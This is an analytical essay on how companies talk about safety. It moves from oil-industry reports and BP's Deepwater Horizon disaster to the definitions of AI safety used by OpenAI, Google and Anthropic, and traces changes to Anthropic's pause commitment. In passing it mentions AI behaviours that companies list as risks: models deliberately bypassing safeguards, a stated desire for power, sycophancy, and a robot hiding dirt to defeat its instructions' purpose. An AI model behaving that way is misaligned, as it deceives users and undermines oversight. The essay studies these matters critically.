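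Vanvik's discussion of Equinor's disclaimer raises a similar difficulty. In 2021 Equinor stated ambitions to halve its net emissions by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050. Near the end of the same report, it listed both among its forward-looking statements and warned readers not to "place undue reliance" on them. Vanvik suggests that this could be read as a retraction, but she also explains that almost all annual reports include such a disclaimer to protect management from legal liability. A company that fully intended to meet its targets would include one too, so the disclaimer is weak evidence of Equinor's intentions. It still matters to an auditor that the company has tried to limit its liability for missing the targets. An AI developer that sells shares to the public has the same legal reason to include a disclaimer.

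Vanvik's analysis is stronger when she compares statements within a single report. In 2020 Equinor announced its net-zero ambition and also wrote of "potential historically high production levels in 2025" from its Norwegian fields. Equinor has been fairly open about this tension, explaining that it needs cash from its existing business to pay for the transition. Vanvik says she did not assess whether Equinor carried out its plans.

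Alexander and Ponton, in *Big oil and climate change*, go further and judge a company's conduct. They analysed TotalEnergies' 112-page, 27,774-word sustainability and climate report from 2024. Software counted 161 uses of "emissions", often next to "reduce" or a synonym, and 69 uses of "renewable", compared with 78 of "gas". They also collected what they call purr-words, pleasant-sounding terms such as "clean", "balanced" and "sustainable". Then they compared this vocabulary with evidence about the business. TotalEnergies produced 1.845 million barrels of oil a day in 2019, and a Greenpeace report on 12 European oil companies found that none got more than 1.35% of its 2022 energy production from renewables. Alexander and Ponton conclude that the findings appear to support the charge of greenwashing, meaning a misleading show of environmental concern.

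Comparing a company's emphasis with its output is a good idea, but the word counts also need a baseline. Any company would use "emissions" often in a report on its climate progress, even if that progress was real. Alexander and Ponton could have counted the same words in a wind company's report, or in what TotalEnergies tells its investors.

They also leave the company little chance of passing, because they count both vague prose and detailed figures against it. They object, reasonably, that TotalEnergies describes a portfolio "combining" renewable and gas-fired power without giving the proportions. But they also say that the amount of numerical detail in the performance tables at the end of the report tends to obscure the company's impact from non-specialists, even though those tables were the obvious place to look for the missing proportions.

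Tutar and Gasimov (2026), in *The discursive construction of ideological stability*, read the annual environmental, social and governance reports of ExxonMobil, BP and Shell from 2014 to 2024. They combined Fairclough's method with deconstruction, the philosopher Jacques Derrida's approach of looking for unstable meanings and opposed pairs of terms. They concluded that talk of sustainability had become a way to maintain corporate legitimacy. But they had assumed from the start that the reports served to legitimise the companies, so their conclusion adds little support for that view.

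Li and colleagues (2022), whose study Vanvik summarises, used a better design for an audit. They compared climate keywords in oil companies' annual reports with the companies' strategies and investment data. Use of the keywords increased significantly, but the strategies consisted mainly of pledges, and spending on clean energy remained minimal. If spending had risen too, the result would have favoured the companies.

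### BP's language before the Deepwater Horizon explosion

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and started a vast oil spill. On 15 April (14 April according to BP's archive), BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, had addressed shareholders at the annual general meeting. His speech is a natural place to look for signs of danger inside the company, if close reading can reveal them.

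Craig and Amernic (2016), in *CEO speeches and safety culture*, analysed that speech and 18 others that Hayward gave before the explosion. They found that his language contributed to an ideology of economic efficiency and cost control in a way inconsistent with an enduring safety culture. Safety culture means, roughly, the shared values, attitudes and habits that determine how seriously and how well an organisation manages safety. Craig and Amernic think a chief executive's language both reflects this culture and helps create it.

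BP also wrote explicitly about safety in its *Sustainability Review 2009*. It called its goal of "no accidents, no harm to people and no damage to the environment" fundamental to its activities, and added that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011), which quotes the review, doesn't dispute the improvement but argues that BP had concentrated on the wrong kind of safety.

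### Preventing injuries and preventing disasters

Safety engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means controlling dangerous materials and energy to prevent leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people. It depends on design, inspection, maintenance, alarms and training. A refinery can reduce its injury rate with better handrails and protective boots while a critical pipe continues to corrode.

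BP had received a detailed warning about this distinction three years before the Gulf explosion. In March 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, recommended an independent panel, which BP set up under former Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker panel, visited the company's five American refineries, interviewed staff and managers, surveyed the workforce and examined internal documents. Technical consultants also reviewed process safety at each site.

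The panel concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable, which created false confidence inside the company. This suggests that BP's own managers believed the injury figures were reassuring. The same sentence about injury rates in a sustainability report could therefore come from a sincere mistake or from public relations. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it treated a fall in rude or offensive answers as evidence that its model would not help someone make a weapon.

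The National Commission described a longer history of failures. After three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, the British safety regulator found that group policies "set high expectations but these were not consistently achieved". A gas line ruptured on a North Sea platform in 2003, and BP admitted breaking the law by allowing pipes to corrode. In 2006 its pipelines in Alaska leaked 212,252 gallons of oil. At the Macondo well, the Commission found that BP and its contractors communicated poorly, and that decisions that saved time and money were made without fully appreciating the risks.

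The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reached similar conclusions. One of the Board's investigators saw an "eerie resemblance" between the Texas City and Gulf explosions, the Insurance Journal (2012) reported. BP's corporate policies focused on production, personal safety and "lagging" indicators, which measure harm after it has happened. BP had developed a robust system for managing risk after Texas City, but the Macondo well did not benefit from it. Organisational researchers call such a gap between formal policy and daily practice decoupling. An analyst who read only a description of the new system could reasonably have been impressed.

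Some of this evidence agrees with Craig and Amernic's reading. A former BP engineer told the Commission that the company's ferocity in controlling costs was "mind-numbing and terrifying". The Chemical Safety Board's report on Texas City found that BP had set targets to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, although much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair. But the Baker panel's 11 experts, who had access to staff and documents, did not find enough information to conclude whether BP ever intentionally withheld money from safety projects to save costs. An analysis of speeches, which has less evidence to draw on, could not have settled that question either.

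The internal evidence also contained details that a chief executive's language cannot explain. The Baker panel found a very positive and trusting atmosphere at the Cherry Point refinery but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting, although all four had the same corporate leadership. Other companies also contributed to the Gulf disaster, through failures that even a perfect reading of Hayward's speeches would have missed. Transocean, which operated the rig and employed nine of the 11 people who died, did not monitor the well adequately. Halliburton prepared cement that had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests.

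Asking the workers directly did not produce an unmistakable warning either. At Transocean's request, reviewers surveyed staff on the Deepwater Horizon in mid-March 2010 as part of a wider study of the company's operations. They judged the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management", but 46% of participating crew members felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The second finding is alarming in hindsight, but a manager who received both in March might have paid more attention to the favourable one.

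### What the BP case proves

Craig and Amernic knew about the explosion when they chose and interpreted the speeches. Their interpretation may still be right, but it is hard to know what they would have concluded without that knowledge. Hayward was speaking to BP's shareholders, who expect to hear about costs and returns. If the well had held, an analyst might have described the same emphasis on efficiency as ordinary financial discipline.

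People who wrote closer to the event interpreted BP's record differently. A week after the explosion, the Financial Times called it "somewhat unfair" to link the new accident with Texas City and Alaska, because BP's general safety performance had continued to improve under Hayward (*Safety lessons in a dangerous industry*, 2010). The National Commission itself notes that BP's recent drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent. An independent expert monitoring BP's response to the Baker panel found that its American refineries had met virtually all their 2009 targets, though much work remained.

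The other difficulty is that Craig and Amernic studied only BP, through nineteen speeches by Hayward. To know whether his way of speaking signals danger, we need to know how often companies speak that way and then have no disaster. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one large oil company in 50 will have a disaster next year, and that every company heading for one talks as Hayward did. If 90% of the remaining companies also talk that way, hearing such a speech raises the probability of disaster from 2% to about 2.2%, which makes it almost worthless as a warning. If only 30% of them do, the probability rises to about 6.4%, which would justify a closer look. We can't tell from Hayward's speeches whether the real share is closer to 90% or 30%.

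A company may also change its language because of a disaster. BP's archive lists 14 speeches by its executives between January 2010 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion that April, and none has "safety" in its title. Later titles include "Strengthening safety, restoring trust, building value", from March 2011, and "A safer, stronger BP", from January 2012. Titles are only a rough guide to content, but a reader who took talk about safety as a sign of safe operations would have become more confident in BP just after its worst accident.

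*Using "CEO-speak" to prioritize a safety culture* (Craig and Amernic, 2023) later advised chief executives to use the word "safety", avoid platitudes, show genuine commitment, cite meaningful measures and acknowledge operating risks. The advice is sensible, but if most executives follow it, their language will become less useful for telling careful companies from careless ones. BP's *Sustainability Review 2009* already used the word, professed commitment and cited a measure. Safety engineers would have to judge whether that measure was meaningful.

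A fairer test would start with many companies, chosen without regard to their accident records. Researchers would remove names and dates from the speeches, ask several readers to rate them against written criteria, and only then look up what happened. Because disasters are rare, they could also count more frequent events, such as leaks and kicks (sudden flows of fluid into a well). Craig and Amernic's study is a reason to try this test, which might show that language has some predictive value.

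Analysts could have asked some useful questions about BP without hindsight. From January 2007, anyone could read the Baker panel's warning about injury rates and check which measures BP used in its public statements. The 75% reduction that BP reported combined injuries with spills. It was relevant to process safety because it included spills, but it covered only harm that had already occurred. An analyst could have asked BP how many inspections were overdue, how often critical alarms had failed, and how many kicks its wells had experienced. The answers were in the internal records of BP and its contractors.

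## What do AI companies mean by "safety"?

BP reported falling injury rates as progress on safety, while the Baker panel was worried about explosions. In writing about AI, "safety" covers a much wider range, from chatbots that upset their users to machines that escape human control. An analyst who says a company defines safety too narrowly or too loosely needs a standard for comparison, and the available standards conflict.

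### Rival definitions of safety

The oldest standard comes from safety science, the engineering discipline behind safety rules in industries such as cars and nuclear power. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) summarises the field's dominant definition of a safe system as one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Some risk always remains, so someone has to judge how much is acceptable, and the answer varies with the industry and the use.

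Fearnley and Habli argue that people who write about AI have stretched this definition. They call this "concept creep", a term from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that ideas about harm tend to spread in two directions. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The word later spread to milder acts, such as single incidents, which Haslam calls vertical creep, and to new settings, such as offices and the internet, which he calls horizontal creep. In AI, "safety" has crept vertically from injury and severe trauma to users' moods and emotional wellbeing. Horizontally, it has spread to systemic injustices, such as biased hiring software, and existential risks, such as human extinction.

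The last example is debatable. Extinction would be the greatest possible harm to human health, so a safety engineer could include it without broadening the meaning of "safety". Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also covers the loss of human agency and autonomy, which is a different kind of harm from an injury.

They leave open whether the creep is progress. A wider concept encourages developers to look for more kinds of harm and specify which ones they mean, but it can also become too vague to use. John Tasioulas, the director of an AI ethics institute at Oxford, complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

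Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This wide definition covers bias, invasions of privacy and engineered pandemics. They reject the common practice of reserving the term for catastrophes caused by future systems, because the label affects which research gets priority and which experts politicians consult.

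Even this definition has limits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that questions about who holds power and whether they hold it legitimately are not naturally questions about harm. Accountability proposals are mainly about justice for people AI has already harmed, and count as safety only to the extent that they also prevent harm. The two philosophers are defining a research field, so applying their definition to a company's publications takes an extra step.

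Drawing on earlier scholarship, De and colleagues go beyond the absence of harm and treat safety as "the intertwining of inclusion, equitable access, transparency, and accountability". By this standard, a chatbot that harmed no one could still fall short if its developer wasn't accountable to anyone.

Companies' safety frameworks focus much more narrowly, mainly on mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a minority add other dangers, such as unlawful discrimination on a large scale or child sexual exploitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the frameworks as tools for managing "specified risks", which is fair, because a company can write a policy on a few dangers without claiming that safety involves nothing else.

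### One document by several standards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how much the choice of standard matters. It covers "severe harm", by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to bring about in the same way without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

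If an AI system unfairly rejected thousands of job applicants, Harding and Kirk-Giannini would call this a safety problem, but it would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI does track whether a model can make AI research five times faster. Faster research does not in itself injure anyone or damage anything, but the company reasons that new dangers could emerge faster than its staff could identify and control them.

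| Standard | What looks too narrow in OpenAI's choice of harms | What looks too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Safety science | It leaves out accidents that kill or injure fewer than thousands | It includes self-improvement, which is not itself an injury or damage |
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini's harm reduction | It leaves out bias, invasions of privacy and other lesser harms | Nothing obvious |
| De and colleagues' broad definition | It leaves out exclusion and unequal access as well | Nothing obvious |

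Judged by the oldest standard, the same document therefore covers too narrow a range of severity and too broad a range of dangers. A critic who used only one column of the table would give a misleading account of it.

OpenAI explains the narrow focus in a footnote, writing that its other safety work covers many harms below this level. For example, OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion elsewhere, through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. So an analyst can't treat a topic's absence from the framework as neglect. Still, OpenAI promises in the framework to hold back a model that reaches a high level of a tracked capability until adequate safeguards are in place, but it makes no such promise there about harms it handles elsewhere.

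OpenAI now has a second definition of catastrophic risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. This framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference. OpenAI explains that its older framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it sets out the company's own approach and sometimes goes beyond the law. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. An accident that killed 200 people would meet the threshold in the new framework but not the one in the older, voluntary framework. Neither threshold is OpenAI's definition of safety, though a hurried reader could easily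 quote either as one.

### How De, Lima and Zou chose and coded their texts

De and colleagues picked OpenAI, Google and Anthropic based on chatbot market share. They considered Microsoft but left it out because most of its documents addressed business customers.

For each company, the researchers used Google to search its website for pages containing at least one of seven words: "harm", "responsibility", "trust", "safety", "transparency", "accountability" and "mitigation". They collected the top 25 results per company and checked them for relevance, finishing by July 2025. Their corpus (the set of texts chosen for a study) of 75 documents contains 38 updates, such as blog posts about new policies or committees, 28 opinion or perspective pieces, and nine help or research documents. The corpus therefore shows more about how companies explain themselves to the public than about the detailed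 rules in their frameworks.

The first author drafted the content codes from a random sample and revised them with the second author. Both then coded five more random documents from each company, refined the codes, and repeated the process before the first author coded the whole collection. In the final comparison, the team looked for omissions and alternative interpretations as well as explicit statements. The team published the documents and the codebook, so other researchers can check how much the results depend on one coder and on Google's ranking.

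The study reports six findings. Three are about the topics of responsibility, governance and risk, which companies discuss under the heading of safety. The other three are about how companies build authority, present safety as changing and global, and use metaphors when they discuss it.

### Responsibility and accountability

The finding on responsibility depends on the difference between forward-looking responsibility and accountability. Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to prevent harm, for instance by testing a model or training staff. Accountability, as De and colleagues use the term, is the obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. If a chatbot gave a patient dangerous medical advice, a promise of better tests would meet the forward-looking duty, but accountability would require somebody to explain the failure to the patient and face the consequences.

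The three companies wrote a lot about prevention and described it as a task shared by developers, users, governments and civil society. Google wrote that "getting AI right requires a collective effort". De and colleagues found that the companies left it unclear who would face consequences when harm occurred. On a critical reading, spreading responsibility this widely may leave an injured person with no one to hold accountable.

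The innocent explanation is that many parties do affect the outcome. A developer can't control everything users do with a general-purpose tool, and legislators and courts decide who is liable. Google made a related point when it urged governments to be cautious about new liability rules, because the wrong ones "might place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety". It wanted changes only after thorough research showed that existing contract, tort and other laws had failed. This position suits Google, but it also partly answers the question of who is accountable by leaving that to existing law for now. A critic could reply that an injured user may struggle to prove fault in a system whose workings are secret, which would be a stronger objection than saying Google left the matter open.

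This finding also depends on how safety is defined. If accountability is part of safety, as De and colleagues hold, a safety page that leaves it out is incomplete. On Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, the same page may describe safety well, even though the company still owes the public an explanation of other matters.

Companies have since begun to describe what they will do after something goes wrong. In its 2026 legal framework, OpenAI commits to investigating the root cause of safety incidents and to reporting them to the authorities where the law requires it. This comes closer to accountability than anything De and colleagues quote, but explaining an incident to a regulator does not compensate its victims.

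### Governance and authority

On governance, De and colleagues found that companies emphasised their own committees and policies while asking for limited regulation. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", a phrase that could fit either of two motives. On a critical reading, the companies are trying to set the terms of their own supervision, but a company that sincerely wants effective regulation would also object to rules that burden companies without reducing any danger. In the same document, Anthropic urged governments to act promptly, and De and colleagues note that the companies supported enforceable requirements to publish risk policies and test results. The bills a company supported or opposed, and the amendments it requested, would be better evidence of its motive.

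A closely related finding is that companies present themselves as the natural authorities on safety. OpenAI, for example, says in its charter that to deal effectively with advanced AI's effects on society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". This makes commercial competition sound like a precondition for safety, and it reduces the standing of academics and regulators who have no such models. The claim has a practical argument behind it, because researchers can't study how the most capable models behave without access to them, but developers could give outside researchers that access.

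De and colleagues also interpret OpenAI's announcement of a Safety and Security Committee, which named its members and expert advisers, as a display of authority. It may have been one, but an analyst who criticizes agent deletion, in which a text leaves out the people responsible, can hardly object when a company names them. The list of members is more revealing than the decision to publish it. The committee would make recommendations on critical safety decisions, and its members included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

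Google's remarks on self-regulation raise a similar problem. The company argued that self-regulation and co-regulation were the most effective approach in the vast majority of cases. But it wrote that leaving decisions to companies "would be undemocratic" for some uses that could transform society. De and colleagues conclude that Google strengthened its authority over everything else by treating these cases as exceptions. This is plausible, but it treats an explicit limit on corporate power as evidence of that power. It would help to know what statement from Google they would have accepted as a genuine limit.

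### Risk, iteration and metaphor

De and colleagues found that the companies listed a wide range of risks and presented safety as a continuous cycle of testing, monitoring and improvement. Anthropic's list included "sycophancy and a stated desire for power", where sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Google's ranged from technical failures and biased outputs to models that deliberately bypass their safeguards. A long list can make a company look diligent while leaving it free to choose which risks to work on. But identifying hazards is a normal part of risk management in any industry, and a company with a short list would face accusations of hiding something. Whether the company says what it will do about each risk matters more than the length of the list.

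The companies also described safety as changing and never finished. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and that it releases systems gradually and uses what it learns to improve them. De and colleagues think this emphasis on unpredictability gives companies room to fail. Each accident can be treated as a lesson, and the public takes part in an experiment it hasn't agreed to.

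The innocent explanation is strong here because the description is largely accurate. Safety engineers normally assess a system for a known purpose in a known setting, but a general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose, and its developers update it often. A developer's tests can also miss abilities that users later discover with better tools or techniques. OpenAI therefore treats the capabilities it finds in one round of testing as a minimum.

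Both readings can be right about the same sentence. "Iterative" correctly describes how engineers learn about these systems, but the public can't tell from it how much the company must know before release. Drug makers also learn from patients after a medicine goes on sale, but regulators still require trials first. An analyst should look for what the company promises to establish before release and what would make it withdraw the product. If it has stated neither, the talk of learning from experience gives it the leeway that De and colleagues describe.

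They found that the companies also presented safety as a global matter, because AI's effects cross borders and many people use it. This framing can make a company's private decisions seem like service to humanity. But a widely used chatbot does affect people in many countries, including some with little ability to regulate it.

The sixth finding concerns metaphors and analogies. In arguing that AI needs evaluation, Anthropic noted that "nuclear power stations have continuous radiation monitoring and regular site inspections". The comparison lends AI companies some of the credibility of an industry that answers to outside inspectors. But readers can also use it against Anthropic by asking who inspects the company and what happens if it fails. Google's example of a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet is simply a good explanation of how a machine can follow its instructions and defeat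 their purpose.

De and colleagues use "metaphor" rather loosely. Their examples include Anthropic's plan to test whether its models could help people create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Anthropic meant this literally, and a reader who took it as a figure of speech would miss a concrete commitment to testing.

### OpenAI's vocabulary from 2015 to 2025

To study this question, Wilfley and colleagues counted words in 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's website, covering December 2015 to July 2025. They also examined 180 of its publications. Some of their yearly counts for the web articles follow.

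| Year | "Safe" or "safety" | "Risk" | "Alignment" | "Ethics" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 121 | 19 | 5 | 2 |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 57 | 0 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 37 | 1 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 40 | 7 |
| 2025 (to July) | 322 | 199 | 18 | 3 |

"Alignment" refers to making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. The word was rare until 2022, when OpenAI used it almost as often as "safe" or "safety", but in 2023 and 2024 OpenAI used it far less often than those words. Only 16 of the 424 articles contained "ethics" or a related word, and most of those used it once. The article that used it most was about a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text. Such words were more common in the publications, appearing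 in 31 of 180, and two of the three texts that used them most had outside co-authors.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, which favours technical staff over social scientists and affected communities, and that it increasingly leaves out the vocabulary of ethics. The counts support the first conclusion better than the second, because OpenAI had hardly ever used the word "ethics" on its website and so didn't abandon it there. The word doesn't appear in the web articles before 2019, and its use peaked in 2024.

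The counts for "safety" are raw, so some of the increase may only mean that OpenAI was publishing more text. Part of the 2019 figure comes from Safety Gym, the name of a software tool. Counts can also mislead when a word has a technical meaning. OpenAI's web articles used "policy" 143 times in 2017, mostly to mean the rule by which a program chooses its next action. Wilfley and colleagues noticed this because they also examined the phrases in which the word appeared.

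Wilfley and colleagues call OpenAI's practice "ethics-washing", which usually means using talk of ethics to improve a company's reputation without accepting real constraints. The charge is odd because OpenAI almost never mentions ethics. It would make more sense to say that OpenAI now uses talk of safety this way, but showing that would require evidence that its safety commitments don't constrain it. Engineers may also simply prefer "safety", "bias" or "harm" to "ethics" because these words seem more specific. Wilfley and colleagues found that "bias" and "discrimination" rarely appeared alongside "ethics" in the publications, so OpenAI did discuss some ethical problems under other names.

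### Future threats and present harms

*Catastrophic Yet Beneficial* (Molina Avila, 2025), a master's dissertation written at the London School of Economics in 2024, is an earlier study of how OpenAI talked soon after ChatGPT made it famous. It examined whether OpenAI's warnings about future catastrophes obscured harms that AI was already causing. It used Ruth Wodak's discourse-historical approach, which interprets texts in light of their historical background. The analyst looks at how a text names people and things, the qualities it gives them, the arguments it makes, whose perspective it takes, and whether it strengthens or softens its claims.

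For the dissertation, Molina Avila analysed Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, two interviews from the same year, and the safety pages of OpenAI's website in June 2024. Molina Avila found that OpenAI described AI as both immensely beneficial and potentially catastrophic, spread responsibility across society, and presented technological progress as inevitable. Altman told the senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and that companies bear a lot of responsibility "but tool users do as well". Molina Avila argues that this language makes OpenAI look responsible while steering lawmakers away from bias, disinformation and job losses.

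Some of the quotations don't fit this argument well. Altman also told the senators that GPT-4, a model already on the market, would "entirely automate away some jobs". Molina Avila treats this as an example of inevitability, because Altman added that better jobs would follow. But Altman was openly predicting that a current product would cause a present harm. His claim that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks" is better evidence of playing down present harms.

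The choice of texts makes the balance between present and future hard to judge. Molina Avila found the interviews by searching for "OpenAI on risks" and analysed only the parts of the hearing relevant to the research theme. The website pages included those of two teams whose job was to prepare for more dangerous future systems, so their focus on the future is unsurprising. But OpenAI chose which pages to list under "Safety", and a visitor in June 2024 could have concluded that the company thought of safety mostly in terms of the future. Molina Avila acknowledges that other analysts could reach different conclusions from the same material.

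### Where the three studies agree

All three studies find that OpenAI's public writing treats safety chiefly as the management of risk and gives less attention to questions of justice. They also argue that this way of writing strengthens the company's authority, and that outsiders shouldn't let companies set the terms of the debate. De and colleagues and Molina Avila both argue that talk of shared responsibility makes it harder to see who must answer for harm.

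This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because all the researchers took texts from OpenAI's website and began from scholarship critical of technology companies. Only De and colleagues also studied Google and Anthropic, and none of the studies covered Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. The evidence is therefore strongest for OpenAI up to mid-2025.

The studies also differ on how much "safety" includes. Molina Avila found that OpenAI mentioned present harms only briefly. De and colleagues found that companies discussed bias and misuse alongside catastrophes, and Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI's web articles grouped security, governance and public engagement under safety. The difference may come from the years and pages the researchers chose. A researcher could check this by listing the harms named in everything a company published about safety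 in a single year, and recording whether the company attaches an action, a deadline and a responsible person to each.

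## Can the method test a safety framework against its own commitments?

To find out whether a company's safety framework attaches an action, a deadline and a responsible person to each danger, an analyst has to examine it one promise at a time. Critical discourse analysis supplies many of the questions, because agent deletion, nominalisation and modality all affect who has to do what. But it has no fixed rules for recording the answers, so the analyst has to add some. Anthropic's pause commitment is a good test of such rules. The company rewrote the commitment in February 2026, and people still disagree about whether the company broke a promise or only changed a policy.

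### A procedure a reader could repeat

1. Collect every version of the framework and save dated copies, since companies sometimes replace a text without changing its version label. Before reading, write down what a favourable result would look like.
2. Extract every sentence in which the company promises, plans or permits itself to do something. Include the footnotes, appendices and definitions.
3. For each sentence, record who acts, the verb, its modality, the trigger, the threshold, the remedy, who decides and who may revise the text.
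4. Find the matching sentence in the next version and mark the commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, moved or deleted. Do the same for any definition it relies on.
5. Compare the commitment with the company's announcements, essays, filings and reports.
6. Note whether an outsider could verify it from published text, from a public event, only with access to the company, or not at all.

Modality, or how strongly a commitment is worded, needs its own coding rule. The wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) varies in strength. The company "will publish" a risk report every three to six months, which is a promise with a deadline. It "will strive" to advance its recommendations for the industry, which is a promise to make an effort. It "expect[s]" to keep meeting its standard for the simpler chemical and biological weapons, but "cannot make guarantees". This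 last statement is a forecast, so the company could fail to meet the standard without breaking a promise.

A goal can be specific enough to check, at least in part, even when the developer doesn't firmly commit to it. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, as "not hard commitments". Yet one goal, set in February 2026, was fairly precise. Anthropic aimed, by 1 January 2027, to find ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed on 6 October. An outsider can check the original wording, the deadline and the claimed completion date. Anthropic judged the comparison itself, however, and an outsider would need the underlying results to check it.

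### The pause commitment before and after February 2026

The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe, unless the company has put in place measures that will keep risks "below acceptable levels". The rest of the policy pairs each capability threshold with the safeguards it requires.

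The commitment had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Version 1.0, from September 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. This condition was much easier to meet.

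Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A duty to delay remains only in an appendix, where it applies in two scenarios. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained.

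| Field | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Verb and modality | A "commitment not to train or deploy" | "Will delay" development and deployment |
| Trigger | A model needs safeguards that are not in place | A highly capable model, plus either a clear lead or strong evidence that all such rivals are safe |
| Threshold | Several, for dangers such as biological weapons | One: a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one |
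| Remedy | No training or release until risks are acceptable | Delay "as needed" |
| Exception | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | In the lead scenario, Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same |
| Who may revise | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors | The same |
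| What outsiders can verify | Whether a model came out, but only partly whether its safeguards were adequate | Whether a model came out, but rarely whether a scenario applied |

Both versions make Anthropic's duties depend on its rivals. Williams and Freund point out that under the old text Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short, whereas under the new one it starts with weaker safeguards and must raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

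The difference matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Anthropic writes in the same appendix that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to determine whether a scenario applies. Under the old wording, it would still have to pause in those cases, because it couldn't show that the exception applied. Under the new wording it doesn't have to pause, since it has no evidence that the duty has begun.

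An analyst who compared only the modal verbs would miss this, because "will delay" is a firm promise and the change is almost entirely in what triggers the delay.

### What has changed since version 3.0

Anthropic (2026) still lists version 3.4, from July, as the newest on its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026. The two scenarios are the same in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), but in a new passage above them Anthropic says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The changelog dates the change on this subject to version 3.1, from April.

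Anthropic (2026) explained that revision in its update log, saying that it had always been free to pause whenever it thought fit and was only stating this more clearly. The coding supports that description, because to "strongly consider" something is only to think about it, and an outsider could hardly show that the company hadn't. The sentence may still help an employee argue for a pause, but it doesn't restore the obligation that version 3.0 removed.

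A larger change is in the definition of "highly capable", on which both scenarios depend. In version 3.0, it meant a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". By version 3.4, there were two ways to reach the threshold:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automated research and likely to lead to further acceleration.

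In July, Anthropic added that a steady pace of progress would not count, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. This narrows the definition, but the word "expect" widens it, because the company can now cross the threshold before the acceleration shows up in its results. Anthropic explained the July change in its changelog, so a careful reader could find it, though not by comparing the delay clause alone.

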